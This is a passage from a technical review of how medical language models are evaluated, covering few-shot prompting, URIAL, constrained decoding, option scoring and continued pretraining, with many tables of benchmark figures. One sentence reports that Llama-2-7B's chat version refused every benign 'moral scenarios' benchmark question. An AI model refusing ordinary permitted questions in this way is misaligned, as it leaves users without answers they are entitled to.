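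The gains from fine-tuning may be somewhat inflated. Before fine-tuning, the team corrected wrong labels on 178 of the 258 sentences labelled "NA". If the prompting tests used the old labels, some of the GPT-3 answers marked wrong on this class were correct.

### Meditron with examples

Tests by Meditron's developers give the best evidence that examples can work for a medical base model. Hernández Cano and colleagues drew the solved examples at random from the training questions, repeated this with three random seeds and averaged the results. They took the most probable next token from the whole vocabulary as the model's answer and compared it with the correct one. The model therefore had to put the right label first, but any text after that didn't count.

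The table gives accuracy in percent, with the reported spread across the three draws after "±". The fine-tuned versions trained on each test's questions and received no examples in the prompt.

| Model | Examples | PubMedQA | MedMCQA | MedQA, 4 options | MedQA, 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3 | 49.1 ± 51.1 | 37.9 ± 1.2 | 35.4 ± 4.3 | 29.1 ± 0.9 |
| Meditron-7B | 3 | 69.3 ± 15.1 | 36.3 ± 1.4 | 37.4 ± 3.3 | 28.7 ± 0.8 |
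| Meditron-7B, fine-tuned | 0 | 74.4 | 59.2 | 52.0 | 47.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | 5 | 72.8 ± 7.3 | 52.4 ± 0.2 | 58.4 ± 1.0 | 49.0 ± 0.9 |
| Meditron-70B | 5 | 79.8 ± 0.5 | 53.3 ± 0.5 | 59.8 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 1.2 |
| Meditron-70B, fine-tuned | 0 | 80.0 | 65.1 | 65.4 | 60.7 |

Hernández Cano and colleagues don't report invalid-answer rates, but every correct answer must have been usable. With three examples in the prompt, Meditron-7B therefore gave a usable answer to at least 69.3% of PubMedQA questions on average, compared with 1% in Hariprasad's zero-shot test. The tests also differed in software, numerical precision and the method for reading answers, so the examples may not account for the whole difference, but it is large enough to leave little doubt that they helped.

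On PubMedQA, five examples in the prompt brought the 70-billion-parameter model within 0.2 points of its fine-tuned version. On the exam questions, fine-tuning added between 6 and 23 points. It also trained the models on thousands more questions (about 160,000 for MedMCQA), so the gap is not due only to the form of the answers.

Llama-2-7B averaged 49.1 on PubMedQA, with a spread of 51.1. The paper doesn't define the spread, and 51.1 is slightly more than the largest possible standard deviation of three percentages with that average, so it may be some wider interval. Either way, different draws of examples must have produced very different scores. Continued pretraining raised the average by 20 points and cut the spread to 15.1, so some of the gain may come from Meditron following the pattern more reliably, and not from better medical knowledge.

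Scoring only the first token can also be unfair to instruction-tuned models. Hernández Cano and colleagues tested the tuned version of Mistral-7B as released, and it scored 17.8% on PubMedQA, about half the score expected from guessing. A chat model that opens with a phrase such as "Based on the abstract" gets no credit, even if "yes" follows a few words later. Comparing that score with Meditron's 69.3% would make a base model with examples in its prompt look far better than it is.

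### Examples for models that already have instruction tuning

In *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found large improvements from adding a single example to the prompt. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and sorted the models' faulty responses into three groups. "Inconsistent" responses address the prompt but vary in format, "missing" ones are empty, and "hallucinated" ones fail to address the prompt.

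Llama 2 had by far the most faults. On 315 abstracts about the biology of cancer, 102 of its zero-shot responses were hallucinated and 69 were inconsistent. Adding one example to the prompt cut these numbers to 0 and 23. On MedQA, 402 of its 1,273 zero-shot responses were inconsistent, and adding one example also cut this number sharply. GPT-4 had no faults on the cancer abstracts and only a few missing answers on MedQA.

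These counts show that one example can improve the format of responses from a model that already has instruction tuning, but they provide little evidence about base models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both have instruction tuning. The paper calls the third model simply "LLaMA 2 13B", but the replies it quotes begin with phrases such as "I'm happy to help!" and "Great question!", which are typical of the chat version. PMC-LLaMA, the only medical model in the benchmark, was tested only after fine-tuning on each task.

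Better formatting did not always improve the answers. On ChemProt, which asks how chemicals and proteins interact, one example greatly reduced Llama 2's faulty responses, but its macro F1, an accuracy measure that weights all labels equally, fell from 0.139 to 0.072. Chen and colleagues had extracted answers from badly formatted responses by hand, so the zero-shot score already included many answers that an automatic parser would have missed. A count of valid responses alone would have shown an improvement.

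### Can a prompt replace tuning altogether?

Lin and colleagues argue that instruction tuning and preference training change a model less than people often assume. They fed responses from the chat version of Llama-2-7B to the base model one token at a time. At each position, they checked how highly the base model ranked the chat version's token. The base model ranked it first at 77.7% of positions and among the top three at 92.2%. The differences clustered near the start of responses and in words that convey style or caution, such as "Thank" and "However". After the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could often write a fluent answer by itself.

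This measurement makes the base model look better than it would on its own, because the model always continued text that the chat version had begun. Without that text, it might have started with a second question and never reached the answer. For an exam question, the first token may be the entire answer, and an average over replies of some 200 words is weak evidence about that token.

Lin and colleagues also tested their idea directly with URIAL, a method that puts a system prompt and three fixed examples before the user's request without changing the model's parameters. The example answers imitate a polished chatbot, with a friendly opening, a list of points and a short summary. GPT-4 rated responses to 800 ordinary requests on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the safety of responses to 200 harmful requests. The table gives the average scores out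 of 5.

| Base model | Base model, no examples | Base model with URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | Not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

URIAL beat the tuned versions of the two stronger models but not that of Llama-2-7B, on which Meditron-7B is based. The style of the examples mattered a lot. Plain examples raised Llama-2-7B's score only to 3.18, and similar requests retrieved from a collection of 800,000 raised it to 3.72. Since clear, engaging answers are rated higher, examples with these qualities have an advantage. Lin and colleagues don't recommend URIAL as a general replacement for tuning, which they expect coding, mathematics and interactive agents to still need.

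Later work has narrowed the claim. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested URIAL on more base models with MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. On the first turn, only Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B matched their official tuned versions, and Lin and colleagues had already tested both. On the second turn, the base models scored significantly worse than the tuned ones, possibly because the prompt contains no example of a longer conversation. *RIDE* (2025) chose and restyled its examples more systematically, and found that base Mistral-7B outperformed its tuned version on three datasets. This supports the method, but URIAL already worked well on Mistral-7B. According to *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025), it remains unclear how far the approach works for small models, which are the ones a clinic could most easily run.

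In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied how little a base model has to change to follow instructions. They compared Llama-2-7B, and several altered versions of it, with a version instruction-tuned on 1,030 examples. A language model judged which response to each request was better, so two equally good models would each win 50% of comparisons. The plain base model won 2.4%.

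One altered version was trained on the 1,030 responses without the requests, yet it won 43.3% of its comparisons. The base model seems to have learned in pretraining which responses fit which requests. In a separate test, it gave the right response a higher probability than the response to some other request 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned model did.

Other versions were each trained on a single narrow task. The version trained only on school mathematics problems had a win rate of 23.7%, and the one trained only on poems had a win rate of 22.9%. Both could answer unrelated questions in ordinary prose. The version trained on chess games had a win rate of only 2.1% and answered nearly every request with more chess moves.

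Hewitt and colleagues also got a base model to follow instructions with no training at all. They wrote three rules that adjust the probability of each next token $w$ after a text $x$:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The three rules make the response more likely to end as it grows, penalise tokens that have already appeared, and raise or lower the probabilities of 15 specific tokens. One of these is the left angle bracket, which the base model tends to produce when it starts copying the chat template. Suppose the bracket has a probability of 0.5 and "The" has 0.2 (invented numbers). If the rules make the bracket a hundred times less likely relative to everything else, the probability of "The" rises to about 0.4 and an answer can begin. With all three rules, the base model had a win rate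 of 24.4%, and removing any one of them reduced this to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

These results suggest that a base model is not far from following instructions, but they don't make instruction tuning unnecessary. Training on responses alone still uses the kind of data that medical papers lack, and the version with rules lost about three in four comparisons. Instructions in the pretraining data could explain some of the effect in Llama 2, but results were similar for OLMo-7B, whose developers did not deliberately include any.

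The failure with chess may be the most relevant result for medical models. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that it occurred partly because chess games begin in so few ways. A model fine-tuned to output one of four labels has even less variety to learn from, so it may answer any request with a label. Hewitt and colleagues advise developers to test a model tuned for one task as thoroughly as a general chatbot, because its behaviour on other requests is hard to predict.

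### What examples cost

Examples take up space that a medical record may need. URIAL's prompt uses 1,011 tokens with three examples and 2,026 with eight. Meditron-7B can process 2,048 tokens, so the longer version would leave 22 for the user's question and the answer. This limit is also why Hernández Cano and colleagues used only three examples with the smaller model. Software can save time by storing and reusing the computation for a fixed set of examples, but the examples still take up the same number of tokens.

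When prompts with whole reports exceeded BioMedLM's input limit, He and colleagues tried splitting them and discarding the longest cases. Splitting led to more free-form responses, and discarding made the results less stable. Chen and colleagues had to shorten Llama 2's inputs on three kinds of task when they used five examples. In a clinical setting, the missing text could contain the key finding.

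The choice of examples matters too. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* describes URIAL as highly sensitive to it and to text-generation settings. Lin and colleagues got almost the same score with a second set of three examples on Mistral-7B, 4.64 instead of 4.63, but one alternative set on one model is weak evidence of stability. For their test scores, He and colleagues drew examples five times and used the prompt that did best on separate validation questions. A hospital that picks its examples without such a check may get worse results than they reported.

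Choosing the examples most similar to each new case can help, but not on every task. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify articles about COVID-19, its macro F1 rose from 0.59 with one fixed example to 0.65 with the most similar one and 0.71 with the five most similar. For finding the names of diseases and chemicals, the most similar example worked less well than a fixed one.

A model may also copy the answer in an example. Llama 2's accuracy on PubMedQA fell from 55.2% to 26.6% when Chen and colleagues added one fixed example, then rose to 60.0% with five. GPT-3.5's fell from 65.6% to 46.0%, then rose to 69.2%. One example can show only one of the three permitted answers, and a model that tends to repeat it will do badly if that answer is uncommon. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and GPT-4's accuracy rose with one example, but the possibility of copying is a reason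 to include at least one example of each answer.

When a task calls for longer output, a model can copy more than a label from the examples in its prompt. In a test by He and colleagues, BioMedLM was given a report on a patient's feet that described severe hammertoes and a displaced joint at the base of the big toe. Its summary mentioned the hammertoes, left out the joint and added "no acute osseous abnormalities", followed by an administrative job number. Both additions came word for word from an example about another patient. BioMedLM then started to write an invented report. Software can remove that report by cutting the output off at the word "Report:", but the copied finding is harder to catch because it looks like any other line of the summary.

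## Does an unusable answer hide real knowledge?

An unusable answer can hide knowledge, but in medical models it seems mostly to hide knowledge the general-purpose original already had. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared seven medical models with the models they were adapted from. When the models wrote freely without examples in the prompt, the medical version did significantly worse in 31 of 89 comparisons. When software made both versions choose a permitted letter, the medical version did significantly worse in 13 comparisons and significantly better in only 15, with no significant difference in the other 61.

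### Three ways to score the same question

Suppose a prompt contains the question "Which electrolyte disturbance typically causes tall, peaked T waves on a heart tracing?" The options are (A) low potassium, (B) low sodium, (C) high potassium and (D) low calcium, and the prompt ends with "Answer:". The correct option is (C). The table shows invented probabilities that a base model might give to the next token, before and after software restricts the choice to the four letters.

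| Next token | Probability | Probability with only letters permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Line break | 0.55 | 0 |
| "Question" | 0.20 | 0 |
| "C" | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| "A" | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| "B" | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| "D" | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| All others | 0.13 | 0 |

At temperature 0, the software picks the line break, and the model might continue with "Question: What is the normal range of serum sodium?" An answer parser finds no letter in this text and records UNKNOWN. Parsing the free text measures what an application would receive, along with any mistakes the parser makes, but it hides the model's preference for C over the other letters.

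Option scoring ignores the written text and compares the probabilities of the four letters. C has the highest probability, so the model gets the mark. This method measures whether the model ranks the right option above the wrong ones. The score doesn't show that the four letters together had a probability of only 0.12.

Constrained decoding produces text, but it sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the rest. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the new probability of a token $s$ after a text $x$ as

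$$P_C(s \mid x) = \frac{P(s \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[s \in V_C]}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{s' \in V_C} P(s' \mid x),$$

where $V_C$ is the set of permitted tokens. Here $Z$ is 0.12, and C rises from 0.06 to 0.50. When the answer is a single letter and the temperature is 0, constrained decoding always picks the same letter as option scoring. The two can differ when the software samples tokens at random, which would yield C only half the time here, or when the answer has several tokens.

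Some benchmarks score the full text of each option instead of its letter. In the "cloze" version that *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes, software appends each option to the question separately. The model never sees the alternatives, so their order can't affect the result, but their length can. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) corrects for length by averaging the log-probabilities of an option's $\ell$ tokens:

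$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Correcting for length by averaging the log-probabilities of an option's tokens, instead of summing them, can reverse an answer. For example, if one option has three tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and another has one token with a probability of 0.3, their sums are −2.08 and −1.20, so the shorter option scores higher. Their averages are −0.69 and −1.20, which puts the longer option ahead.

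### A forced answer always looks valid

Constrained decoding picks the most probable of the four letters, so even a model that guesses will have an invalid-answer rate of zero. Its score is meaningful only when compared with chance.

Forcing an answer also turns detectable failures into errors that are harder to detect. If the software samples the first token in the potassium example, it gets the right letter 6% of the time, a wrong letter 6% of the time and no letter 88% of the time. With the constraint, half the answers are right and half are wrong, and a format check can't detect the wrong ones.

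Nguyen and colleagues prove that a constraint doesn't reduce expected accuracy if it permits the correct answer and if the prompt, the expected format and any reasoning before the answer stay the same. The probability of the correct answer $Y^*$ becomes $P(Y^*)/Z$, which is at least $P(Y^*)$ because $Z$ is never more than 1. (For longer answers, $Z$ is the product of its values at each step.) The proof counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error. It also allows wrong answers to become more common, as they do in the example. In tests on mathematical and symbolic problems, they found that constrained decoding matched or beat free generation when they kept these conditions equal.

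Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, got an apparently opposite result with models of under 3 billion parameters. Ray asked for answers in JSON, a format that software can read, and then enforced the format with constrained decoding. Valid outputs rose from 61.5% to 100%, but correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, and outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. Much of the fall in accuracy arises because, without the constraint, correct answers in malformed JSON still earned credit. Counting only answers that software could use, accuracy was 12.0% without the constraint and 11.0% with it, which is much closer to what the proof predicts.

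One of Ray's results is harder to explain this way. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had to turn meeting requests into calendar entries, and all its outputs were valid with or without the constraint. The constraint still lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 48.0%, almost always because the duration was wrong. In one case, the model turned a request for 30 minutes into an entry for 180. If the prompt was identical and the constraint permitted the text the model would otherwise have written, blocking tokens should have changed nothing. The two conditions probably differed in some detail, such as the order of the fields or the spacing.

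A base model may be especially vulnerable to such distortion when its answer has many tokens. According to *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), the distortion depends on how much probability the model gave to permitted continuations, and it accumulates with each step. The paper's remedy is to let the model draft freely, then apply the constraint to a second version based on that draft. This raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics in strict JSON from 15.24% to 39.0%. But the remedy requires a draft that contains an answer, and a base model may write another question instead.

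### Medical models and their originals

Jeong and colleagues paired each medical model with the model it was trained from, so the two had the same size and architecture and differed only in the medical training. They tested the models on both versions of MedQA, on MedMCQA and PubMedQA, and on nine medical or biological subjects from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams.

The researchers also chose prompts separately for each model. They tried a default layout and ten randomly assembled ones, which varied details such as the heading before the question and the brackets around the letters. When the prompt included three solved examples, they also tried ten sets of examples, for 110 combinations. Each model used the combination that scored best on separate validation questions. For models with an official layout for such questions, they kept that layout and varied only the examples.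 The remaining format failures are therefore mostly ones that a reasonable search for a better prompt didn't fix.

For each test, the researchers resampled the questions 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty in the difference between the two models. A medical model "won" if the 95% confidence interval lay entirely above zero, "lost" if it lay entirely below, and otherwise tied. In greedy decoding (free generation at temperature 0), a response that matched more than one option counted as wrong, even if one of them was correct. In constrained decoding, the model's answer was the most probable letter.

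The table converts the published percentages into numbers of tests, in the order wins–ties–losses. Each model took 13 tests, except Clinical-Camel-70B, which took 11 because its training data included MedQA questions.

| Medical model | Original instruction-tuned? | Greedy, no examples | Constrained, no examples | Greedy, 3 examples | Constrained, 3 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Yes | 1–9–3 | 1–10–2 | 4–9–0 | 3–7–3 |
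| Meditron-70B | No | 0–8–5 | 4–6–3 | 0–9–4 | 2–9–2 |
| Clinical-Camel-70B | No | 3–7–1 | 2–8–1 | 0–7–4 | 1–8–2 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | No | 0–6–7 | 0–7–6 | 1–8–4 | 1–9–3 |
| Meditron-7B | No | 0–9–4 | 3–10–0 | 0–3–10 | 1–12–0 |
| BioMistral-7B | Yes | 4–9–0 | 4–9–0 | 6–7–0 | 1–12–0 |
| BioMedGPT-LM-7B | Yes | 0–2–11 | 1–11–1 | 0–1–12 | 1–9–3 |
| All | | 8–50–31 | 15–61–13 | 11–44–34 | 10–66–13 |

Removing format failures turned many of the medical models' losses into ties, but few into wins. With three examples in the prompt, losses fell from 34 to 13 and wins from 11 to 10. The change was clearest for BioMedGPT-LM-7B. Without examples, it lost 11 of 13 tests when it wrote freely but tied 11 when it had to choose a letter. Its medical training had evidently made its answers harder to use without removing much of what the original model knew.

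The results for Meditron-7B, the model Hariprasad tested, partly support the idea that unusable answers can hide medical knowledge. Without examples, it had no wins and four losses when it wrote freely, but three wins and no losses when it couldn't give an invalid answer. With three examples, it won only one test and tied the other 12. OpenBioLLM-8B is a counterexample. It lost seven tests when it wrote freely and six when it couldn't give an invalid answer, so format explains little of its deficit.

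A tie is weak evidence that two models know equally much, because some of the tests are small. Medical genetics, for example, has 100 questions. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20 of them, the confidence interval for the difference in scores extends about 9 points in each direction, so a real advantage of 5 points would usually count as a tie. The win and loss counts also depend on how each model scores compared with its original. The constraint can raise both scores, so a model may lose fewer tests partly because its original gained less.

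Jeong and colleagues couldn't reliably reproduce Meditron's published results with its official prompt layout, so they searched for other layouts. Prompts still matter under constrained decoding, where software removes every invalid answer. In that setting, the medical models appeared to win 68.0% of zero-shot comparisons when the researchers used the medical model's best prompt for both models and ignored statistical uncertainty. The figure was 16.9% when they chose a prompt separately for each model and applied a significance test.

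### Clinical notes and fine-tuning

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) extends the same group's comparison to ten medical models and eight tests based on clinical notes. Constrained decoding made less difference on these tests. When prompts included no examples, the medical models' share of losses against their originals fell from 36.0% to 28.0%, while their share of wins rose from 28.0% to 34.7%. BioMedGPT-LM-7B, which had often refused to answer or written irrelevant text, went from losing all eight tests to winning four. BioMistral-7B did worse against its original, losing seven tests instead of four.

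Clinical-Camel-70B won seven of the eight tests under both methods. Its developers trained it partly on conversations, starting from a version of Llama 2 without instruction tuning. Jeong and colleagues caution that its advantage on prompts without examples may be exaggerated, since the base model may not answer them reliably. But the advantage persisted when both models had to give a valid answer, so unreadable output can't fully explain it. Training on requests may also help a model process a question that comes with a long note. If so, constrained decoding can underestimate a base model's knowledge, because it corrects the form of the answer but not how the model processes the request.

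The extended study also fine-tuned both models in each pair on each test's training questions to remove format differences. The medical models then won 14 of 26 comparisons on medical knowledge and lost none, with an average gain of 1.6 points. On clinical notes, 68 of 75 comparisons were ties. Continued pretraining on medical text therefore seems to give the models a small benefit, which may come partly from their learning more from the fine-tuning questions.

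These results qualify the 2024 findings, but they are not an independent replication because they come largely from the same researchers. *MeditronFO*, from another team, supports part of the argument, since some of the gain it measured from medical training was an improvement in format. Most of the models compared are based on Llama 2, Llama 3 or an early Mistral, so later medical models could do better against the models they were built from.

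### Why published scores don't predict written answers

Option scoring, which ranks the probabilities of the answer options, became common partly because base models such as GPT-3 followed instructions too poorly for researchers to interpret their text (Wang, Hu and colleagues, *Look at the Text*, 2024). *PalmX 2025* (2025), a benchmark of Arabic and Islamic culture, describes option scoring as a common method in testing software such as the Language Model Evaluation Harness. The method also takes little computation. According to *From Understanding to Generation* (2025), it needs one pass through the model for each option, whereas a written response needs one for each token.

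A published score of this kind does not measure the invalid-answer rate. On 100 questions like the potassium example, option scoring would give the base model 100% and a parser would give it zero. Someone who chose the model for its score and built an application that reads its generated text would get no usable answers.

Rankings can also mix the two kinds of score. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* uses option scoring for models with public parameters, but scores commercial models on generated text because their developers don't provide the probabilities that option scoring needs. According to Jeong and colleagues, BioMistral's developers restricted its output to the option letters when they tested it, so its published scores don't measure how often it would have written a letter without that restriction.

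Confidence figures derived from option scores have a similar weakness. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested models on questions about patient records with both free text and option scoring, using the same prompts. It converted the option scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and recorded the highest as the model's confidence. In the potassium example, this would give a confidence of 50%, although the model had given C a probability of only 6%.

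Many clinical questions come without answer options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests measure the ability to tell answers apart and allow shortcuts that don't help a model produce an answer. A model might pick high potassium because the other three options seem less likely, yet never mention potassium when a doctor describes the ECG and asks for the cause.

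### When tuned models write something else

In instruction-tuned models, option scoring can give a different answer from the one the model writes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most probable option letter at the first token with the choice in the full response. Among six tuned models, the two disagreed on between 9.0% and 51.4% of MMLU questions. On questions about public opinion, the rate reached 66.2%. The follow-up, *Look at the Text*, added Gemma-7B and gave these results for MMLU:

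| Tuned model | Disagreement | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Mistral-7B (version 0.2) | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |

First-token scoring, which Meditron's developers also used, is inaccurate when a response doesn't begin with the answer. Gemma usually starts by repeating "Answer:", even when the prompt asks for a single letter. The first-token probabilities of A, B, C and D then describe continuations the model is unlikely to write. The first token is even less informative in models that reason at length before they answer. Scoring a later token helped slightly, but when Wang and colleagues reworded the questions or reordered the options, the results were still less stable than the written answers.

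Copying can also make the first-token choice differ from the written answer. When the prompt contained a sample ending in "Answer: C", the first-token method chose C about 85% of the time for Llama-2-70B, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

Option scoring can produce an answer where a user would get none. Llama-2-7B's chat version refused every question in the MMLU subject "moral scenarios", which describes possible wrongdoing and asks for a judgement. Option scoring still produced a letter for each question, which may reflect a judgement that the refusals hid.

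Reading the text better reflects what a user sees, but it requires a good parser. On the opinion questions, simple string matching correctly identified the model's choice in only 55% of responses, while a language model that Wang and colleagues trained for this purpose reached 99%. A poor parser can therefore make a tuned model appear to have knowledge it can't express, even when its response states the answer.

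### Which models know more than they write?

The evidence that a model has knowledge it cannot express is strongest when the model succeeds in one format and fails in another. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives an example from outside medicine. Dream-7B, a model that fills in its text over several passes, was 63.9% accurate when it wrote requests to other software in JSON, but only 22.4% accurate when it wrote them in Python. The JSON score shows that the model could often choose the right request, so much of the gap must be due to format.

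Among medical models, this explanation fits BioMedGPT-LM-7B and Meditron-7B best. Both lost many comparisons when they wrote freely and few or none when they had to choose a letter. However, BioMedGPT-LM-7B showed only about as much knowledge as its original. Meditron-7B may have slightly more than its original, given its three wins without examples and its gains after fine-tuning. The explanation fits OpenBioLLM-8B poorly, and it is unnecessary for tuned models whose written answers are already more accurate than their first tokens.

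None of this shows what Meditron-7B knew about the questions it failed to answer in Hariprasad's test. To find out, researchers could score the answer options on the same prompts, shuffle their order, and do the same with Llama-2-7B. If Meditron kept choosing the correct answer when its letter changed, and did so more often than Llama-2-7B, that would mean continued pretraining had added medical knowledge that Meditron's unreadable answers didn't show.

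## Why does reading more domain text not teach a model to answer?

Continued pretraining trains a model to predict the next token of domain text, which contains very few requests followed by responses. A model can therefore become much better at predicting medical prose without getting better at answering medical questions. In one training run reported in *MedLLM* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a very small model halved its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, while its average score on three medical tests went from 29.9% to 30.0%. Whether domain text makes a model worse at answering is less certain, although the best-known study of the question concludes that it does.

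### Further training in three fields

In *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023) started from LLaMA-7B, an early base model from Meta. They trained one copy on PubMed abstracts, one on news covering about 7,000 stocks and one on US court opinions, then tested each copy in three ways. In the prompting tests, they put each task in the prompt, with solved examples for eight of the 13 tasks. In the fine-tuning tests, they first trained the model on questions from each task. In the knowledge probes, the model picked the most probable ending for a text, which requires no skill at answering questions.

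The table gives average scores before and after the training on domain text.

| Field | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 44.2 → 41.7 | 64.2 → 66.5 | 36.5 → 36.9 |
| Finance | 58.6 → 57.6 | 79.9 → 80.9 | No test |
| Law | 34.2 → 35.0 | 42.0 → 45.4 | 45.0 → 45.6 |

According to the abstract, training on raw text adds knowledge but "drastically hurts" prompting ability. That wording is too strong for the averages, two of which fell, by 2.5 and 1.0 points, while the third rose. The best evidence of damage is on PubMedQA, where the score dropped from 59.6 to 52.6, and that of a 13-billion-parameter version dropped from 59.6 to 51.1.

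The evidence of added knowledge is also weak. The probe scores rose by less than a point, and the paper gives no margins of error. Nearly all of the biomedical gain from fine-tuning came from one task, deciding whether two medical questions mean the same thing, where the score rose from 55.4 to 65.6. The other four tasks gained about 0.4 points on average. In law, nearly all of the gain came from sorting Supreme Court opinions by subject.

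These prompting scores also measure something different from Hariprasad's invalid-answer rate. For tasks with fixed options, Cheng and colleagues used option scoring, which always yields a permitted answer. Two of the financial tasks required written answers, and their scores barely changed, with one rising by 0.4 points and the other falling by 0.5.

LLaMA-7B had little ability to write answers even before it was trained on domain text. On SQuAD, a general test in which the answer appears in a passage in the prompt, it scored 0.1 out of 100 without examples. The score rose to only 4.6 after training on raw biomedical text and 6.3 after training on legal text.

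Results from other models vary widely. *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (2025) reports second-hand that FinPythia-6.9B gained an average of 8.3 points on financial tasks after training on about 23.9 billion tokens of financial text. In *IKnow* (2025), plain next-token training of all parameters lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on one question-answering test from 34.71 to 0.2. Unlike LLaMA-7B, that model had already been instruction-tuned, so it had instruction-following ability to lose.

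### Better prediction without better answers

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

Rahman and colleagues found that perplexity fell from 27.3 early in the medical training to 13.62 at the end. This means that the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the correct next token rose from 3.7% to 7.3%.

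A model can make a gain of this size without learning any medical facts, because perplexity depends on the average loss over all tokens, and most tokens reflect grammar, stock phrases and style. Perplexity halves when the average loss falls by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the loss falls by 0.77 on nine tokens in ten and stays the same on the tenth, which might be the name of the right drug, perplexity halves but the model is no better at naming the drug.

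Rahman and colleagues also used option scoring, so invalid answers can't explain the flat test scores. Random guessing would average about 28% on the three tests, so the model knew very little before or after the training. The researchers conclude that at 0.1 billion parameters, about a seventieth of Meditron-7B's size, the corpus taught the model medical language but not facts it could retrieve.

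The experiment has two weaknesses. The flat scores come from few-shot prompts, which the same paper describes as unreliable for a model this small. The corpus, MedFineWeb, may also be less medical than its name suggests. Rahman and colleagues divided general web text into 2 million chunks and, for each of three medical test sets, kept the half most similar to it. They report that the three halves barely overlapped and totalled 3 million chunks after deduplication, which is impossible with a pool of 2 million. Half of a general web sample must also include plenty of non-medical text, so part of the fall in perplexity may come from better prediction of general prose.

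Meditron-7B, a model of a more useful size, shows the same pattern in a milder form. Continued pretraining barely changed its few-shot scores on the exam questions, although it raised its score on PubMedQA.

### How rare questions are in domain text

Cheng and colleagues suspect that domain text lacks variety and, in particular, seldom pairs questions with answers. They searched each corpus for sentences that start with a word such as "what" or "why", end in a question mark and are followed by another sentence. These pairs made up 22.5 of every million tokens in the biomedical corpus, 0.8 in the legal one and 236.8 in the financial one, compared with about 490 in RedPajama, a general pretraining corpus.

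Each model trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 32 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, or at most 0.66 billion tokens in total. At the measured rates, this text contained about 15,000 tokens of questions and answers for the biomedical model and about 500 for the legal model. The same amount of general text would have contained about 320,000.

These counts are a good explanation of why domain text doesn't teach a model to answer, but they don't explain the changes in the prompting scores well. If a shortage of questions had lowered the scores, the legal model's average should have fallen the most, but it rose. The financial model's average fell even though its corpus had ten times as many question-and-answer tokens as the biomedical one.

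The search probably missed many pairs as well. Elsewhere in the paper, only sentences longer than 50 characters count. If the same rule applied here, the search would have skipped "What causes scurvy? A lack of vitamin C." Short exchanges like this are the closest match to an exam question, so the comparison between corpora is more informative than the absolute numbers.

### Exercises made from the text

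AdaptLLM, the remedy that Cheng and colleagues propose, turns each document into a reading-comprehension text. A program uses simple text patterns to extract exercises from the document and adds them after it. The title becomes the answer to "What is a summary?" A sentence with several specialist terms becomes the answer to a request for a sentence that uses them. Two sentences joined by "Therefore" become an example of one statement implying another, and two joined by "However" become an example of contradiction. The model then trains on the whole text with the ordinary next-token loss.

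This method needs few resources, but some of its exercises are wrong. One abstract in the paper's appendix describes pancreastatin, a peptide that affects metabolism, as counteracting insulin overall and also stimulating protein synthesis. Both statements are true of the same peptide, but the extracted exercise labels them a contradiction, probably because the word "However" appears between them.

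AdaptLLM also mixes in general instructions, which are requests and responses from public collections unrelated to the domain. The next table shows average prompting scores for different training data.

| Further training of LLaMA-7B | Biomedicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 58.6 | 34.2 |
| Raw text | 41.7 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
| Text with exercises | 44.3 | 60.0 | 37.0 |
| General instructions only | 43.3 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
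| Raw text and general instructions | 44.8 | 61.7 | 34.7 |
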